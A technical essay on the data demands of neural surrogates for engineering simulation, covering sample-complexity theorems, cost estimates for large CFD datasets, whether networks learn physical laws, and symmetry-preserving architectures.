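where p depends on how smooth the operator and its inputs are. They obtain this by hiding a problem with d parameters inside the operator problem, for every d, and choosing the d that gives the strongest bound. For an operator with one bounded derivative and three-dimensional input fields with three, p is 2. A method that matched this bound would have to double log n to reduce its error fourfold, so 1,000 examples would become a million, and a million would become a trillion. Lanthaler and Stuart had already proved a similar exponential bound on the size of the network, as opposed to the number of examples, in *The Parametric Complexity of Operator Learning* (2023).

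These theorems reach pessimistic conclusions because they assume very little about the physics beyond the smoothness of the operator. The inputs can be any field of a given smoothness, so they can vary independently in any number of directions. The bound also applies to the hardest operator in the class, so it shows that some smooth operators are this difficult to learn, but not that air flow is one of them. The problem remains when the error is averaged over random inputs instead of measured at the worst one. Kovachki and colleagues prove this for the number of examples, and *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) reaches the same conclusion using information theory.

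The number of examples needed grows more slowly when the operator has more structure. Kovachki and colleagues also consider operators that a Fourier neural operator, a common design, can represent with a size that increases only as a power of the accuracy wanted. For these operators, the number of examples also increases only as a power, which is the kind of learning curve that researchers actually observe. The operators for the Navier–Stokes equations and for flow through porous rock are known to qualify in particular settings, but nobody has a general test. *Multiple Neural Operators Achieve Near-Optimal Rates for Multi-Task Learning* (2026) mentions two other ways to avoid the faster growth. The output may depend on the input so smoothly that a power series describes it, or the network may reproduce the steps of a numerical solver.

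### Why steady heat needs so few examples

For one important class of equations, the outlook is far better than a power law. Boullé, Halikias and Townsend (2023), in *Elliptic PDE learning is provably data-efficient*, study elliptic equations, which include the one for steady heat conduction. Imagine a solid block with its surface held at zero degrees and an unknown conductivity that varies from place to place. Each training example pairs a pattern of heat sources inside the block with the temperatures that result. Boullé and colleagues give an algorithm that learns to predict the temperatures for new sources to within ε, using a number of examples that grows roughly as

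(log(1/ε))⁵

if one ignores a slowly growing factor and another for the quality of the training sources. Improving the accuracy from 1% to 0.01% doubles the logarithm, so it takes about 32 times as many examples. With β = 0.5 it would take 10,000 times as many. An earlier bound, which Boullé and Townsend proved in *Learning elliptic partial differential equations with randomized linear algebra* (2021), grew as ε⁻⁶, which means a trillion times as many.

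This is possible first because the problem is linear. The temperature produced by two heat sources together is the sum of the temperatures each would produce alone. One function, the Green's function G(x, y), therefore describes the block completely by giving the temperature at x due to a unit source at y. The learner only has to find G and does not have to explore every possible source pattern.

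G is also simple over long distances. Somebody at the far end of a room can feel how much heat a radiator gives off, but not the shape of its fins. Similarly, a few numbers can describe how one region of the block affects another far from it. The algorithm uses random sources to find these numbers for large, distant regions first, then for smaller, closer ones. It learns the large-scale part most accurately so that its errors do not build up at later stages.

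The sources also have to be suitable. If they are all very smooth, they reveal little of G's fine detail, and the algorithm needs more of them. Boullé and Townsend's earlier theorem likewise assumes that the learner can choose its inputs, which an engineer with a fixed archive cannot do.

Networks can use the same structure in practice. Boullé and colleagues compared three networks on the two-dimensional Poisson equation, the simplest elliptic equation with sources. GreenLearning, which learns G directly, had the lowest error for a given number of examples. On small datasets, the errors of GreenLearning and DeepONet fell exponentially with the number of examples, while the error of a Fourier neural operator fell as a power of that number. All three errors eventually stopped falling, because the solver's grid is finite and because training got stuck before finding the best weights.

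The theorem applies to one block at a time. A different shape has a different G, so a surrogate that has to predict across many shapes has no such guarantee, even for heat conduction.

Turbulent airflow is not linear. In the Navier–Stokes equations, the velocity multiplies its own rate of change in space, so the combined effect of two changes is not the sum of their separate effects, and no single G exists. Details do not reliably fade with distance either. A small change where the air leaves a car's rear window can alter the whole wake. Boullé and colleagues note that even wave equations, which can be linear, remain a significant open problem. Waves can carry sharp features a long way without blurring them.

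Contact breaks the assumptions in another way, because a folding panel in a crash exerts no force on its neighbour until they touch, then a large one. Doubling the load does not double the movement, and a millimetre's difference can determine whether the parts touch at all. The metal also stays bent, so the outcome depends on the order of events. A crash surrogate therefore has to learn an operator with kinks and near-jumps, which may be less smooth than even the worst-case theorems assume.

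### Six parameters and twenty-one

PhysicsX tested how the number of shape parameters affects the data required. It used the same solver to simulate two sets of variants of its SUV, one with 6 parameters and the other with 21. A network trained from scratch needed roughly 1.5 times as much data for the 21-parameter set, whereas a grid with ten values per parameter would need 10¹⁵ times as much.

The measurement is rough. PhysicsX compared how many simulations a network trained from scratch needed to match a pretrained one, which was 110 for 6 parameters and 160 for 21. It tried only a handful of training-set sizes, on one vehicle, and used different test cars for each set of variants. But even if the true ratio were 15, it would be far below the grid's.

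Some parameters mattered much more than others. PhysicsX chose the 6 for their influence, as they make large changes to the body, such as to the overhangs and roof. The wider set adds finer details, including the wheels, tyres and diffuser. If these details hardly affect most of the flow, a network can make little use of them and still predict well.

A count of unknown coefficients shows that the added parameters must have mattered little. If drag depended linearly on each parameter, with no interactions, a formula for it would have 7 unknown coefficients with 6 parameters and 22 with 21, about three times as many. With a squared term for each parameter and an interaction between every pair, the counts would be 28 and 253, or nine times as many. The measured ratio of 1.5 is lower than both. Much of the data was probably needed to learn how air flows around this SUV in general, which is common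 to both sets. Each run also supplies pressures and velocities at a very large number of points, not just one drag figure.

Other results suggest that the number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty. DrivAerML varies 16 parameters, not many fewer than the 21 for the SUVs, yet PhysicsX's network ranked the DrivAerML cars better with 12 simulations than the SUVs with 25. In the tests by Sharpe and colleagues, leaving all the blob-shaped bodies out of the training set hardly changed the best network's error on them, but leaving out boxes with two inlets multiplied its error on those boxes by 8.4.

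The worst-case theorems still hold, but they cover functions that could have a bump anywhere, and drag mostly varies more smoothly. It can still jump when air separates from a surface. Whether 160 runs would include such a jump depends on how many parameters must line up to cause it. If three must all be in the upper half of their ranges, about one variant in eight qualifies, and some 20 of the runs would show the effect. If ten must line up, only one variant in 1,024 qualifies, and the runs would probably miss it. A test set of similar size would probably miss it too, so the average error would look fine. An engineer who then used the surrogate to search millions of variants for the lowest drag could easily end up choosing one of those rare variants.

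## What the missing data would cost

In *Fluid Intelligence*, Ashton and colleagues estimate that a general model of industrial air flow needs about a million high-fidelity simulations, which would cost about $52 million. Training a network on them would add less than $1 million. These are order-of-magnitude figures. Several of the inputs are assumed or taken from other work, and plausible replacements put the cost anywhere from $10 million to well over $1 billion.

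### Why accuracy raises the bill twice

The estimate rests on a simple law for a network's total error:

total error ≈ ε + N^(−β)

Here ε is the solver's own error, which stays the same however many runs the network learns from. The second term, which leaves out a constant, is the error the network adds because it has learned from only N runs. The two errors add up in the worst case, when the network misses the solver's answer in the same direction as the solver misses reality.

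Making one error term much smaller than the other is a waste. A network that matches its solver to within 0.1% is of little use if the solver is 3% off. Ashton and colleagues therefore set the two terms equal, so a tighter target requires both more runs and more accurate ones.

More accurate runs need a finer mesh. The law assumes that a solver's error is proportional to the width of its cells, so halving the error means halving the width in all three directions, which gives eight times as many cells. An LES solver of the type they consider also has to halve its time step, because it becomes unstable if the flow crosses much more than one cell per step. Each run then takes 16 times as much computing. RANS solves for a steady flow and has no such limit, so each run takes about 9 times as much.

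With β = 0.43, halving the error also takes five times as many runs. In total, the data would cost about 80 times as much for an LES surrogate and about 46 times as much for a RANS surrogate. Cutting the error from 3% to 1.5% would raise the cost of the LES data from $52 million to more than $4 billion.

### The price of a million runs

For a typical LES run of a car or an aircraft, Ashton and colleagues assume 500 million cells, 200,000 time steps and 2,800 arithmetic operations per cell per step. One NVIDIA GB200 chip, working at 15% of its peak speed, would finish the run in about six and a half hours, which costs $52 at $8 an hour. A RANS run has 100 million cells and only 2,000 steps. Each step takes far more arithmetic because the solver updates all the cells together, but the run costs only about $4.40.

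The number of runs is extrapolated from Poseidon, the network described in *POSEIDON* (Herde, Raonić and colleagues, 2024), which had an error of 9% with about 80,000 examples. By this extrapolation, a 3% error would take a million runs, and the 5% target for RANS would take about 325,000.

| | RANS | LES, time-averaged | LES with saved time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target error | 5% | 3% | 3% |
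| Runs | 325,000 | 1 million | 200,000 |
| Cost of generating the data | $1.4 million | $51.8 million | $10.3 million |
| Cost of training | $31,000 | $0.71 million | $0.40 million |
| Network size (parameters) | 7.5 billion | 56 billion | 3 billion |

The data cost between 26 and 73 times as much as the training. Each target applies separately to each term of the law, so an LES surrogate that meets the 3% target on both could still be 6% away from reality. Published scores usually cover only one of the terms. *CarBench* (2025), which compares surrogates for car aerodynamics, notes that its error figures exclude any difference between the simulations and a real car.

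### What saved time steps add

An LES solver computes the flow moment by moment, but most datasets for surrogates keep only the time average. If engineers saved 100 snapshots from each run, a network could learn to predict a later snapshot from an earlier one. The same physical law governs the flow throughout, so any snapshot can serve as a starting state, which gives up to 5,050 pairs per run. Ashton and colleagues would draw 50 of these pairs at random for each pass through the data.

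Snapshots from the same run resemble one another, so 50 pairs do not replace 50 runs. Ashton and colleagues assume a fivefold saving, based on an experiment by Herde and colleagues with a different network on one type of two-dimensional flow. That network became more accurate as the number of snapshots per run rose from 2 to 3 and then to 8, but did not improve further at 15.

The saving may be smaller for cars. In the experiment, the runs differed in their starting state, and each snapshot supplied another one. Runs in a car dataset differ mainly in the shape of the car, and 100 snapshots of the air behind one saloon contain only one shape. A network could learn a lot from them about how eddies move, but little about how a steeper rear window changes the flow.

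The $10.3 million bill also understates storage, because it allows only 2 gigabytes per run, the same as for runs that keep only an average. If each snapshot took 2 gigabytes, 100 snapshots from each of 200,000 runs would fill 40 petabytes and cost about $4.8 million a year to store. Training the network while the solver runs would avoid this cost, because nobody would have to keep the data. *What if pretraining scientific foundation models didn't require massive datasets at all?*, from the Technical University of Munich, describes a network called Tadpole that was trained this way on synthetic three-dimensional data. The solver would still have to do the computing, however, and a full LES of a car is slower than the generator that produced Tadpole's data, which was built for speed.

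Training would probably cost more too. Ashton and colleagues set the size of the network from the number of runs, so fewer runs gave them a smaller network. But by their law, the size needed to reach the 3% target doesn't depend on how the data were made. Training a 56-billion-parameter network on the saved time steps would cost about $7 million, not $0.4 million.

### How far off the estimate could be

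The exponent of 0.43 comes from only three points, for which Herde and colleagues trained Poseidon on an eighth, a half and all of their 77,840 simulations. These simulated two-dimensional flows in a square whose opposite edges join up, with no solid object in the flow. When they fine-tuned the same network on 15 other problems, the exponents ranged from 0.10 to 0.99. For flow around airfoils, the problem most like flow around a car or an aircraft, the exponent was 0.30.

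PhysicsX has since measured the exponent on real car shapes, using between 500 and about 16,000 RANS runs and testing on cars whose base design was not in the training set. The exponent was 0.168 for surface pressure, 0.183 for drag and 0.115 for wall shear stress, which is the friction of the air on the bodywork. Only the exponent changes in the next table; the starting point of 80,000 examples at 9% and the price of $52 per run stay the same.

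| β | Origin | Runs for a 3% error | Data bill | Bill after a fivefold saving in runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Theoretical ceiling | 720,000 | $37 million | $7.5 million |
| 0.43 | Poseidon, its own training problems | 1 million | $52 million | $10 million |
| 0.30 | Poseidon, fine-tuned on airfoils | 3.1 million | $160 million | $32 million |
| 0.168 | PhysicsX, pressure on unfamiliar cars | 55 million | $2.9 billion | $570 million |

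The last row is more a warning than a forecast, since it combines an exponent from cars with a starting error from flows in a square. But a general model is meant to predict unfamiliar designs, and PhysicsX's own target would also require a very large amount of data at the current exponent. The company wants an average error of about 0.005 in the drag coefficient of new cars with around 100,000 designs. Its network had an error of 0.032 after training on 18,804 runs. If the exponent stayed at 0.183, reaching the target with data alone would take about 500 million runs. PhysicsX says it aims to improve the exponent as well as add data.

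The estimated price per run may be too low. According to Ashton and colleagues, the largest source of uncertainty is the share of peak speed that a solver sustains. If LES sustained 5% instead of 15%, the total cost would triple to about $155 million. Actual datasets have cost far more per run. The airliner runs in HiLiftAeroML, on meshes no larger than the one assumed here, cost more than $1,000 each. At that price, a million runs would cost more than $1 billion.

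Ashton and colleagues did not measure the error levels either. They chose 3% for LES as an illustration, reasoning that it corresponds to about 1% in total forces. They then derived the 5% for RANS from its mesh, whose cells are about 1.7 times as wide. This derivation is weak because much of the error in RANS comes from the turbulence model and would remain on an infinitely fine mesh. The gap in error between the two methods could be much wider than two percentage points where the air breaks away from the surface.

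The separate count that gave 2.25 million runs divides industrial flow into nine fields, such as aerospace, shipping and the cooling of electronics, and gives each field 100 basic shapes, each shape 50 parameters and each parameter 50 values:

9 × 100 × 50 × 50 = 2,250,000

The result is close to the first estimate but supports it only weakly. All four inputs are rough guesses, and using ten values per parameter instead of 50 would give 450,000. The formula also varies one parameter at a time, so it ignores parameters that act together, and it doesn't include an error target. Some of the nine fields would need more computation per run than air flow does. In combustion, for example, the solver also has to compute chemical reactions.

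The estimate also comes from people with a stake in the answer. Ashton works at NVIDIA, which makes the chips in the calculation. Brandstetter is also at Emmi AI, a company that develops surrogates, and Mishra co-wrote *POSEIDON*. A low figure would suit both companies, because customers are more likely to invest in a model that looks affordable. But the paper gives every input and the code for its cost graphs, so sceptics can put in their own numbers.

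### Whether data is the bottleneck

The claim that data is what holds back machine learning in engineering depends on three premises:

1. Useful models need more examples than engineers have.
2. Generating examples costs more than training on them.
3. More data is not the cheapest way to reduce the error.

For a general model of air flow, the need clearly exceeds the supply. A million LES runs would be more than 500 times as many as HiLiftAeroML contains, and 325,000 RANS runs would be about 16 times PhysicsX's private collection of 20,486. A firm that only wants to rank variants of one saloon may need a few dozen runs, which it can generate itself. Models for many types of car fall in between. *CarBench* estimates that extending its kind of dataset to more car types could take tens or even hundreds of thousands of further simulations and tens of millions of core-hours. At an assumed 4 cents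 per core-hour, that would cost roughly $1 million to $4 million.

Data also costs more than training in all three cases that Ashton and colleagues priced, but at larger scales training would cost more. Doubling the number of runs doubles the cost of data but raises the cost of training about sevenfold, because more data also calls for a larger network. With saved time steps, training overtakes data generation at roughly 1.2 million runs. At 2 million runs, training would cost an estimated $295 million and data $104 million. Ashton and colleagues give this largest model a nominal error of 1%, but they keep the mesh of the 3% solver, so by their own law an error of at least 3% would remain.

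These figures cover only computing. If an engineer spent two weeks repairing the geometry of each of the 900 basic shapes in the second calculation, the work would take about 36 years. Including labour would therefore make data an even larger part of the total, at least until training became the larger cost.

Whether a method that needs less data is cheaper than more data depends mostly on the size of the project. For a single family of cars, 50 more LES runs cost $2,600 at Ashton and colleagues' price, which may well be less than an engineer's pay for a week. Even at $1,000 a run they cost $50,000, so a new method that took a specialist three months to set up would hardly be worth it. For the general model, a method that cut the number of runs fivefold would save about $41 million, and far more if the true exponent is nearer to PhysicsX's.

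The same money can also buy more useful training data if some of the simulations are less accurate. Setinek, Galletti and Brandstetter (2025), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Scaling Laws of Neural Surrogates in CFD*, simulated 611 airfoil cases twice, using an average of 13.4 core-hours for the more accurate version and 4.8 for the less accurate one. On small compute budgets, networks trained on a mixture of the two predicted pressure and velocity better than networks trained only on the more accurate runs. The mixture never improved predictions of wall shear stress, because the less accurate runs had large errors in that quantity.

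A large manufacturer could afford to spend $52 million once, which is about what Toyota's crash tests cost in a year, based on the 2010 figures. But that money would pay only for a model of air flow, and crash, heat and fatigue would each need their own data. Few firms could spend tens of millions of dollars on every product line, and a small supplier could not spend that much even once.

The first two premises hold much more firmly for physical tests. A budget of $52 million buys about 1,700 crash tests at $30,000 each, and training a network on the results would cost almost nothing by comparison. Faster chips will make simulations cheaper, but every crash test will still destroy a prototype.

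## Whether a network that predicts well has learned the law

An engineer would need far fewer simulations if a network could learn the governing law from the first few hundred and apply it to every new shape. Accurate predictions do not show that a network has done this. Astronomers predicted the positions of the planets well for decades before anyone knew what force moved them, and researchers have found networks that similarly predict well without having learned the underlying law.

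### Two ways to predict an orbit

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Somebody who has plotted enough past positions can fit the ellipse and continue along it. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation instead gives the force on the planet at each moment:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Dividing the force by the planet's mass gives its acceleration, and the next position then follows from the last two:

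next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

For a planet on an undisturbed orbit, continuing the ellipse and calculating with the force law give nearly the same forecast. But if a second star passed close by, the planets would leave their ellipses. A network that continues ellipses would need many examples of the new curves, whereas a model that contains the force law would need less data because it would only have to add one more force of the same form. Training on undisturbed orbits still rewards both methods equally, because it scores only the predicted positions.

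### Ten million simulated solar systems

To find out which method a network learns, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, so that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, could predict the next bin much as it would predict the next word. The transformer had 109 million parameters and was trained on 20 billion bin numbers. It predicted the next positions of planets in new solar systems very well, with a squared error about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast in which the planets stay where they are.

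The researchers then gave the trained network 100 small new tasks, each with 100 examples, to see how it generalised. The answers depended in a simple way on the true state of the system (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). A network that had organised orbits by their state would give similar answers for similar states, but this network often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

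It also failed to learn the force. Vafa and colleagues trained it further on the orbits of the real solar system, with 1% of the true forces as examples, and it predicted the rest poorly. The examples were sufficient, since a very simple method that looks up the two most similar known cases did well with them when it received the true state.

The researchers trained the network on about 9,000 more systems, then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to turn its force predictions into a formula. For five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not contain the distance. The same search found Newton's law all five times when they applied it to the simple look-up method's predictions.

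A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a heavy sun, so no network could work out the mass from positions alone, which could make this test unfair. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from every test orbit in the training data, which left only the distance to vary. They also trained a second transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the formula was wrong again. Three language models from 2025 also mostly did badly on a small version of the task, despite the textbook physics in their training data.

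Their tests with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead keep the information they need for prediction and lose some of the rest. Networks trained on lists of moves named a legal next move more than 99% of the time. But when one had to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong in ways that left the same moves legal.

This made it harder for the networks to learn new tasks about the board. Of five types of network, those whose generalisations followed the true board more closely tended to do better. Partial knowledge still helped a lot. Training on game records raised the transformer's accuracy at judging which side had more pieces from 75% to 96%. A network can therefore need less data for later tasks without learning the full rules, which is encouraging for engineers who only want good predictions.

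### What a shorter memory changes

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the transformer's failure to at least three causes. One was the use of separate bins to represent positions. A transformer starts training with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, so it has to learn the map of space from data. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear read-out of a bin's position explained only 86% of the variation, which is too rough for computing distances and therefore forces. Finer bins also require more data. In a simpler test with sine waves, Liu and colleagues found a relationship that implies that doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to maintain the quality of the map.

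Giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers removes this problem, but small errors then build up over a long forecast until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers worked better than bins at every training set size they tried.

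The network still did not compute forces precisely until the researchers shortened its memory. When it could see 100 past positions, a linear read-out of its internal activity explained 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's dimensions and about 90% of the variation in the force. When it could see only the last two positions, the read-out explained 99.9% for the force and about 90% for the ellipse. Two points are too few to fit an ellipse, so the network had to work out the acceleration, as in Newton's method.

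This striking result depended on some knowledge of physics. The choice of two positions relies on knowing that Newton's law fixes the acceleration, so position and velocity determine what happens next. Every orbit in the experiment also had the same sun. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the sun's mass varied tenfold. Two positions aren't enough to determine that mass, so a network with such a short memory could not have predicted those orbits accurately.

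The network with the longer memory, which used Kepler's method, also made better forecasts of the planet's position, because fitting a whole ellipse averages out noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar situations. Vafa and colleagues had retrained their network on new tasks, whereas Liu and colleagues only looked for the force inside theirs, and a network can contain a quantity without using it when it learns something else.

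### Video models and simple mechanics

A network gets less help from video, because it has to find the objects as well as predict their motion. In 2024, researchers trained video generators from scratch on up to 3 million simulated clips of balls that moved steadily, collided or flew in a parabola. With the most data, the error in the speed of a steadily moving ball was 0.012 (in the simulator's units) for sizes and speeds within the training range and 0.427, about 36 times as high, outside it. More data hardly helped outside the range, where a mid-sized network's error fell from 0.433 with 30,000 clips to 0.358 with 3 million.

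The generators appeared to copy the most similar training clip. After training on fast balls that travelled in both directions, a generator might make a slow ball turn round for no reason. The generators were better at combining familiar things in new ways. When the researchers trained them on more combinations of objects, the share of implausible clips fell from 67% to 10%.

Generators that start from large general collections of video have since done better. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained six of them further on 5,206 clips, or about 17 hours, of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training objective contained no physics and only rewarded clips that resembled the true ones.

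A hanging lamp is a pendulum, and its period is 7.1% longer when it swings at 60° than at 10°. Reproducing this difference is a demanding test because most swings in the training clips were small, and the effect behind the longer period accounted for only 0.74% of the squared movement. After seeing two seconds of a true swing, five of the six generators reproduced the longer period. From a single still frame, only a model called Wan did, in three of four attempts. One generator that could continue a wide swing correctly left the lamp frozen at 60° when it had to start the swing itself.

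For comparison, Li and colleagues trained two networks on the same clips without any earlier video training. On cases like those in the training set, their errors were about half of Wan's, and they also reproduced the longer period after two seconds of swing. But they failed on scenes that differed from the training clips. When three objects hung from the ceiling, both merged them into one, because every training clip had shown a single lamp. For lamps shorter or longer than any in training, Wan's swings always implied a length beyond the training range in the correct direction, while those of the other two did so in only 14 to 18 of 36 cases. Comparing the networks only on familiar cases would therefore have favored the two that did worse on unfamiliar ones.

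The same generators do much worse on mechanics without the extra clips. Before training on them, none of the six produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight video generators on 40 tasks with measurable answers. The best, Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100, and Wan scored 35.66. All eight scored above 93 on water levels in connected vessels, where little has to move.

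Free fall was much harder. Gao and colleagues checked whether the distance fallen grew as the square of the time, and the average score was 26.61. Every free-fall clip passed their check for visual consistency, which is worth at least 12 points, so the physics part of the score averaged no more than about 17 out of 100. Their measuring software probably didn't cause the low scores, because it gave artificial clips with correct physics an average of 97.53.

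Impacts are difficult even after special training. When Li and colleagues extended their method to a block that rocks and strikes the floor, the block lost only 31% as much speed at each impact as it should have. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured momentum in generated car crashes by dividing the change in the cars' total momentum by their total momentum before impact. This ratio should be close to zero.

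One generator scored 0.89 before and 0.65 after further training on crash clips, with penalties for violating conservation of momentum and energy. The reference clips of simulated and real crashes scored 0.31, presumably in part because the method has to estimate speeds from video. The training therefore closed about 40% of the gap. Clips in which the cars never touched received a fixed score of 1, so some of the remaining error comes from clips with no collision. The generated videos are no substitute for a finite element simulation.

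### Infants and intuitive physics

Psychologists study what infants expect of objects by showing them impossible events, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen. Infants tend to look longer at these events, which psychologists interpret as surprise. Researchers can test a network similarly, using its prediction error as the measure of surprise. The network passes if its error is higher for a clip of an impossible event than for a matching clip of a possible one, so random guessing would pass 50% of the time.

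PLATO, the network in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, represents a scene as separate objects and tracks each one over time. Its design follows a theory of how infants do this, and it could learn from as little as 28 hours of video. But the dataset supplied the exact outline of every object, so PLATO did not have to find them.

V-JEPA, another network, learns by filling in missing parts of ordinary video and receives no outlines. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports that its largest version chose wrongly in fewer than 1% of pairs on the IntPhys test when the researchers averaged its surprise over each clip. Even a version trained on about a week of video did better than chance.

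This success did not carry over to another test of the same kind. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, a set of videos from head cameras worn by young children. The model scored 50%, the same as guessing. A larger version, trained on more than 10,000 times as much video, scored 52%, while people scored 96%.

V-JEPA's results on IntPhys suggest that a network can learn some of the expectations infants have from video, without a built-in notion of objects. They do not show that infants learn in the same way or from the same amount of data. Infants also touch, drop and throw things, and a network usually sees the same clips many times, so comparing hours of video with hours of childhood is of limited use. The tests also provide little evidence that a network has learned physical laws. A network whose predictions fail when a toy vanishes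 has learned that objects persist, but that does not provide a value for the strength of gravity.

### Searching for a short equation

Other methods search for the equation directly. SINDy, which Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced in 2016, starts with a list of candidate terms and keeps the few that explain the data. Symbolic regression assembles its own terms from simple operations such as addition, multiplication and sine. Both are designed to favor short equations, which lets them work with little data.

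A damped pendulum shows how little they can need. Once the shaking stops, the lamp of Li and colleagues obeys

θ̈ = −a θ̇ − b sin θ

where θ is the angle from the vertical in radians, θ̇ is the speed at which it changes and θ̈ is the acceleration. The constant a measures friction, and b is the strength of gravity divided by the pendulum's length. For a pendulum 1.09 metres long with the same damping as theirs, a = 0.03 and b = 9.

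An experimenter who knows the form of this equation but neither constant can find both from perfect measurements at two instants. Suppose she releases the pendulum from rest at 60°. The friction term is zero at release, the acceleration is −7.79 and sin 60° is 0.866, so b = 7.79 / 0.866 = 9. At the bottom of the swing, sin θ is zero, so the gravity term is zero. The pendulum is moving at about 3 radians per second and slowing by 0.09 radians per second each second, so a = 0.09 / 3 = 0.03.

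Noise in real measurements affects acceleration most, because the experimenter has to calculate it from small differences between angles. If she records the angle every hundredth of a second with an error of 0.001 radians (about 0.06°), the error in the acceleration is about 24 radians per second squared, more than 250 times the 0.09 she needs to measure. A longer record solves the problem, because friction takes away more than half of the swing over a minute, and even a crude instrument can detect that.

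If she does not know the form of the equation, she could give SINDy a list of ten terms, including θ, θ², sin θ and θ̇. Only 45 equations have exactly two of these terms, and a computer can quickly try them all. But she needs data that distinguish them. If the pendulum never swings beyond 10°, θ and sin θ differ by at most 0.5%, and a little noise hides the difference. An equation with θ in place of sin θ is then just as short and fits just as well. One wide swing would help her distinguish the two equations more than a thousand narrow ones, because at 60° the real period is 7% longer than the equation with θ predicts. After seven swings, that equation's prediction is half a swing out of step.

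She has also assumed a good deal before the search begins. She chose to record the angle rather than film the pendulum, which would have given her pixels. She assumed that only angle and speed matter, with no draught or hidden motor affecting the pendulum, and that the law stays the same throughout. Her list must also include the right terms. If friction actually grows with the square of the speed and the list has no such term, SINDy will return the best approximation it can find using the other terms, and that equation will be wrong.

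Lemos and co-authors (2023), cited by Vafa and colleagues, recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on 30 years of orbital data from the real solar system, a tiny amount compared with 10 million simulated solar systems. But they built Newton's laws of motion into the network, which left only the force between the bodies to discover. Liu and colleagues note that successful methods of this type generally rely on strong assumptions, such as symmetry or a small number of terms.

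Engineers have had the equations for air flow since the 19th century and do not need to rediscover them. Equation discovery is more useful for what they still approximate, such as the turbulence model in RANS or the behaviour of a new material, but in those cases nobody can be sure that the list of candidate terms includes the right ones.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, made a much bolder claim about how little data might be needed to discover a law. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), he wrote that by the third frame of a falling apple, a superintelligence with a webcam would already be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, though "perhaps not [as] the dominant hypothesis". The blogger titotal quotes this passage and replies that such frames do not single out one theory.

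Anyone who knows the scale of the picture and the time between frames can calculate the strength of gravity from three frames. At 24 frames a second, the apple falls 17 millimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. But a constant acceleration can fit any three positions, so testing whether the acceleration is constant requires a fourth frame.

Telling one theory of gravity from another is far harder. Under Newton's law, gravity gets slightly stronger as the apple nears the ground. Over a fall of one metre, this moves the apple by about 50 nanometres compared with constant gravity. If each pixel of the webcam covers a millimetre, that is about 1/20,000 of a pixel. The predictions of general relativity and Newton's law differ by much less than that.

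A preference for short theories favours Newton's law over general relativity as an explanation of the falling apple, because Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write down and predicts the same fall to within anything the camera can detect. A defender of Yudkowsky could argue that general relativity is still a short theory, which might take a few thousand bits as a computer program, whereas one frame of video contains millions. But most of those millions describe things like the colour of the apple and the light falling on it.

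Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different things. A sufficiently powerful reasoner might well list general relativity among the possibilities after three frames, since mathematics alone can suggest it. But the frames would give no reason to prefer it to Newton's law. Astronomers had a reason because they had watched Mercury for much longer and found that its orbit turns 43 arcseconds a century (about a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's law predicts.

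## Building symmetries and conservation laws into the network

The energy of a molecule does not depend on which way the molecule faces, and a pendulum without friction keeps the same total energy. A network can learn such facts from examples, or its designers can structure its calculations so that its predictions obey them whatever its weights are. In the second case, the network does not need examples to learn them.

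### One molecule in every orientation

A network f is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the same way:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is any input and g is any transformation from a chosen set, such as all rotations. For example, a molecule has one atom at the origin and another at (1, 0, 0). The bond is slightly stretched, so a force of (−2, 0, 0) pulls the second atom back. Rotating the molecule by a quarter turn moves the second atom to (0, 1, 0) and changes the force on it to (0, −2, 0). An equivariant network that gets the first force right must also get the force right in every other orientation, so one example covers them all. An ordinary network treats the two positions as unrelated inputs. If the output is a single number that the transformation doesn't change, such as the energy, the network is invariant.

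The simplest way to build rotational symmetry into the network is to give it only the distances between atoms, which do not change when the molecule turns. Its predicted energy is then invariant. The force on each atom points in the direction that lowers the energy fastest, so it turns with the molecule. More elaborate networks also pass directional quantities from layer to layer and combine them only by operations that respect rotation. These operations require a lot of computation. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) note in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* that, in their basic form, the computation grows as the sixth power of the angular order, which sets how fine a directional pattern the network can represent. Doubling the order therefore requires 64 times as much computation.

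The alternative is data augmentation, which means training an ordinary network on rotated copies of the examples. The copies add training time but need no new solver runs, because the forces on a molecule rotate with it. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimate that a network needs about 20,000 orientations to learn rotation. They assume that atoms affect each other up to 4 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and that the energy can change noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångströms. The surface of a sphere of radius 4 ångströms has room for about 20,000 patches 0.1 ångströms wide. A large dataset already supplies many of these orientations, because similar groups of atoms occur in it at different angles.

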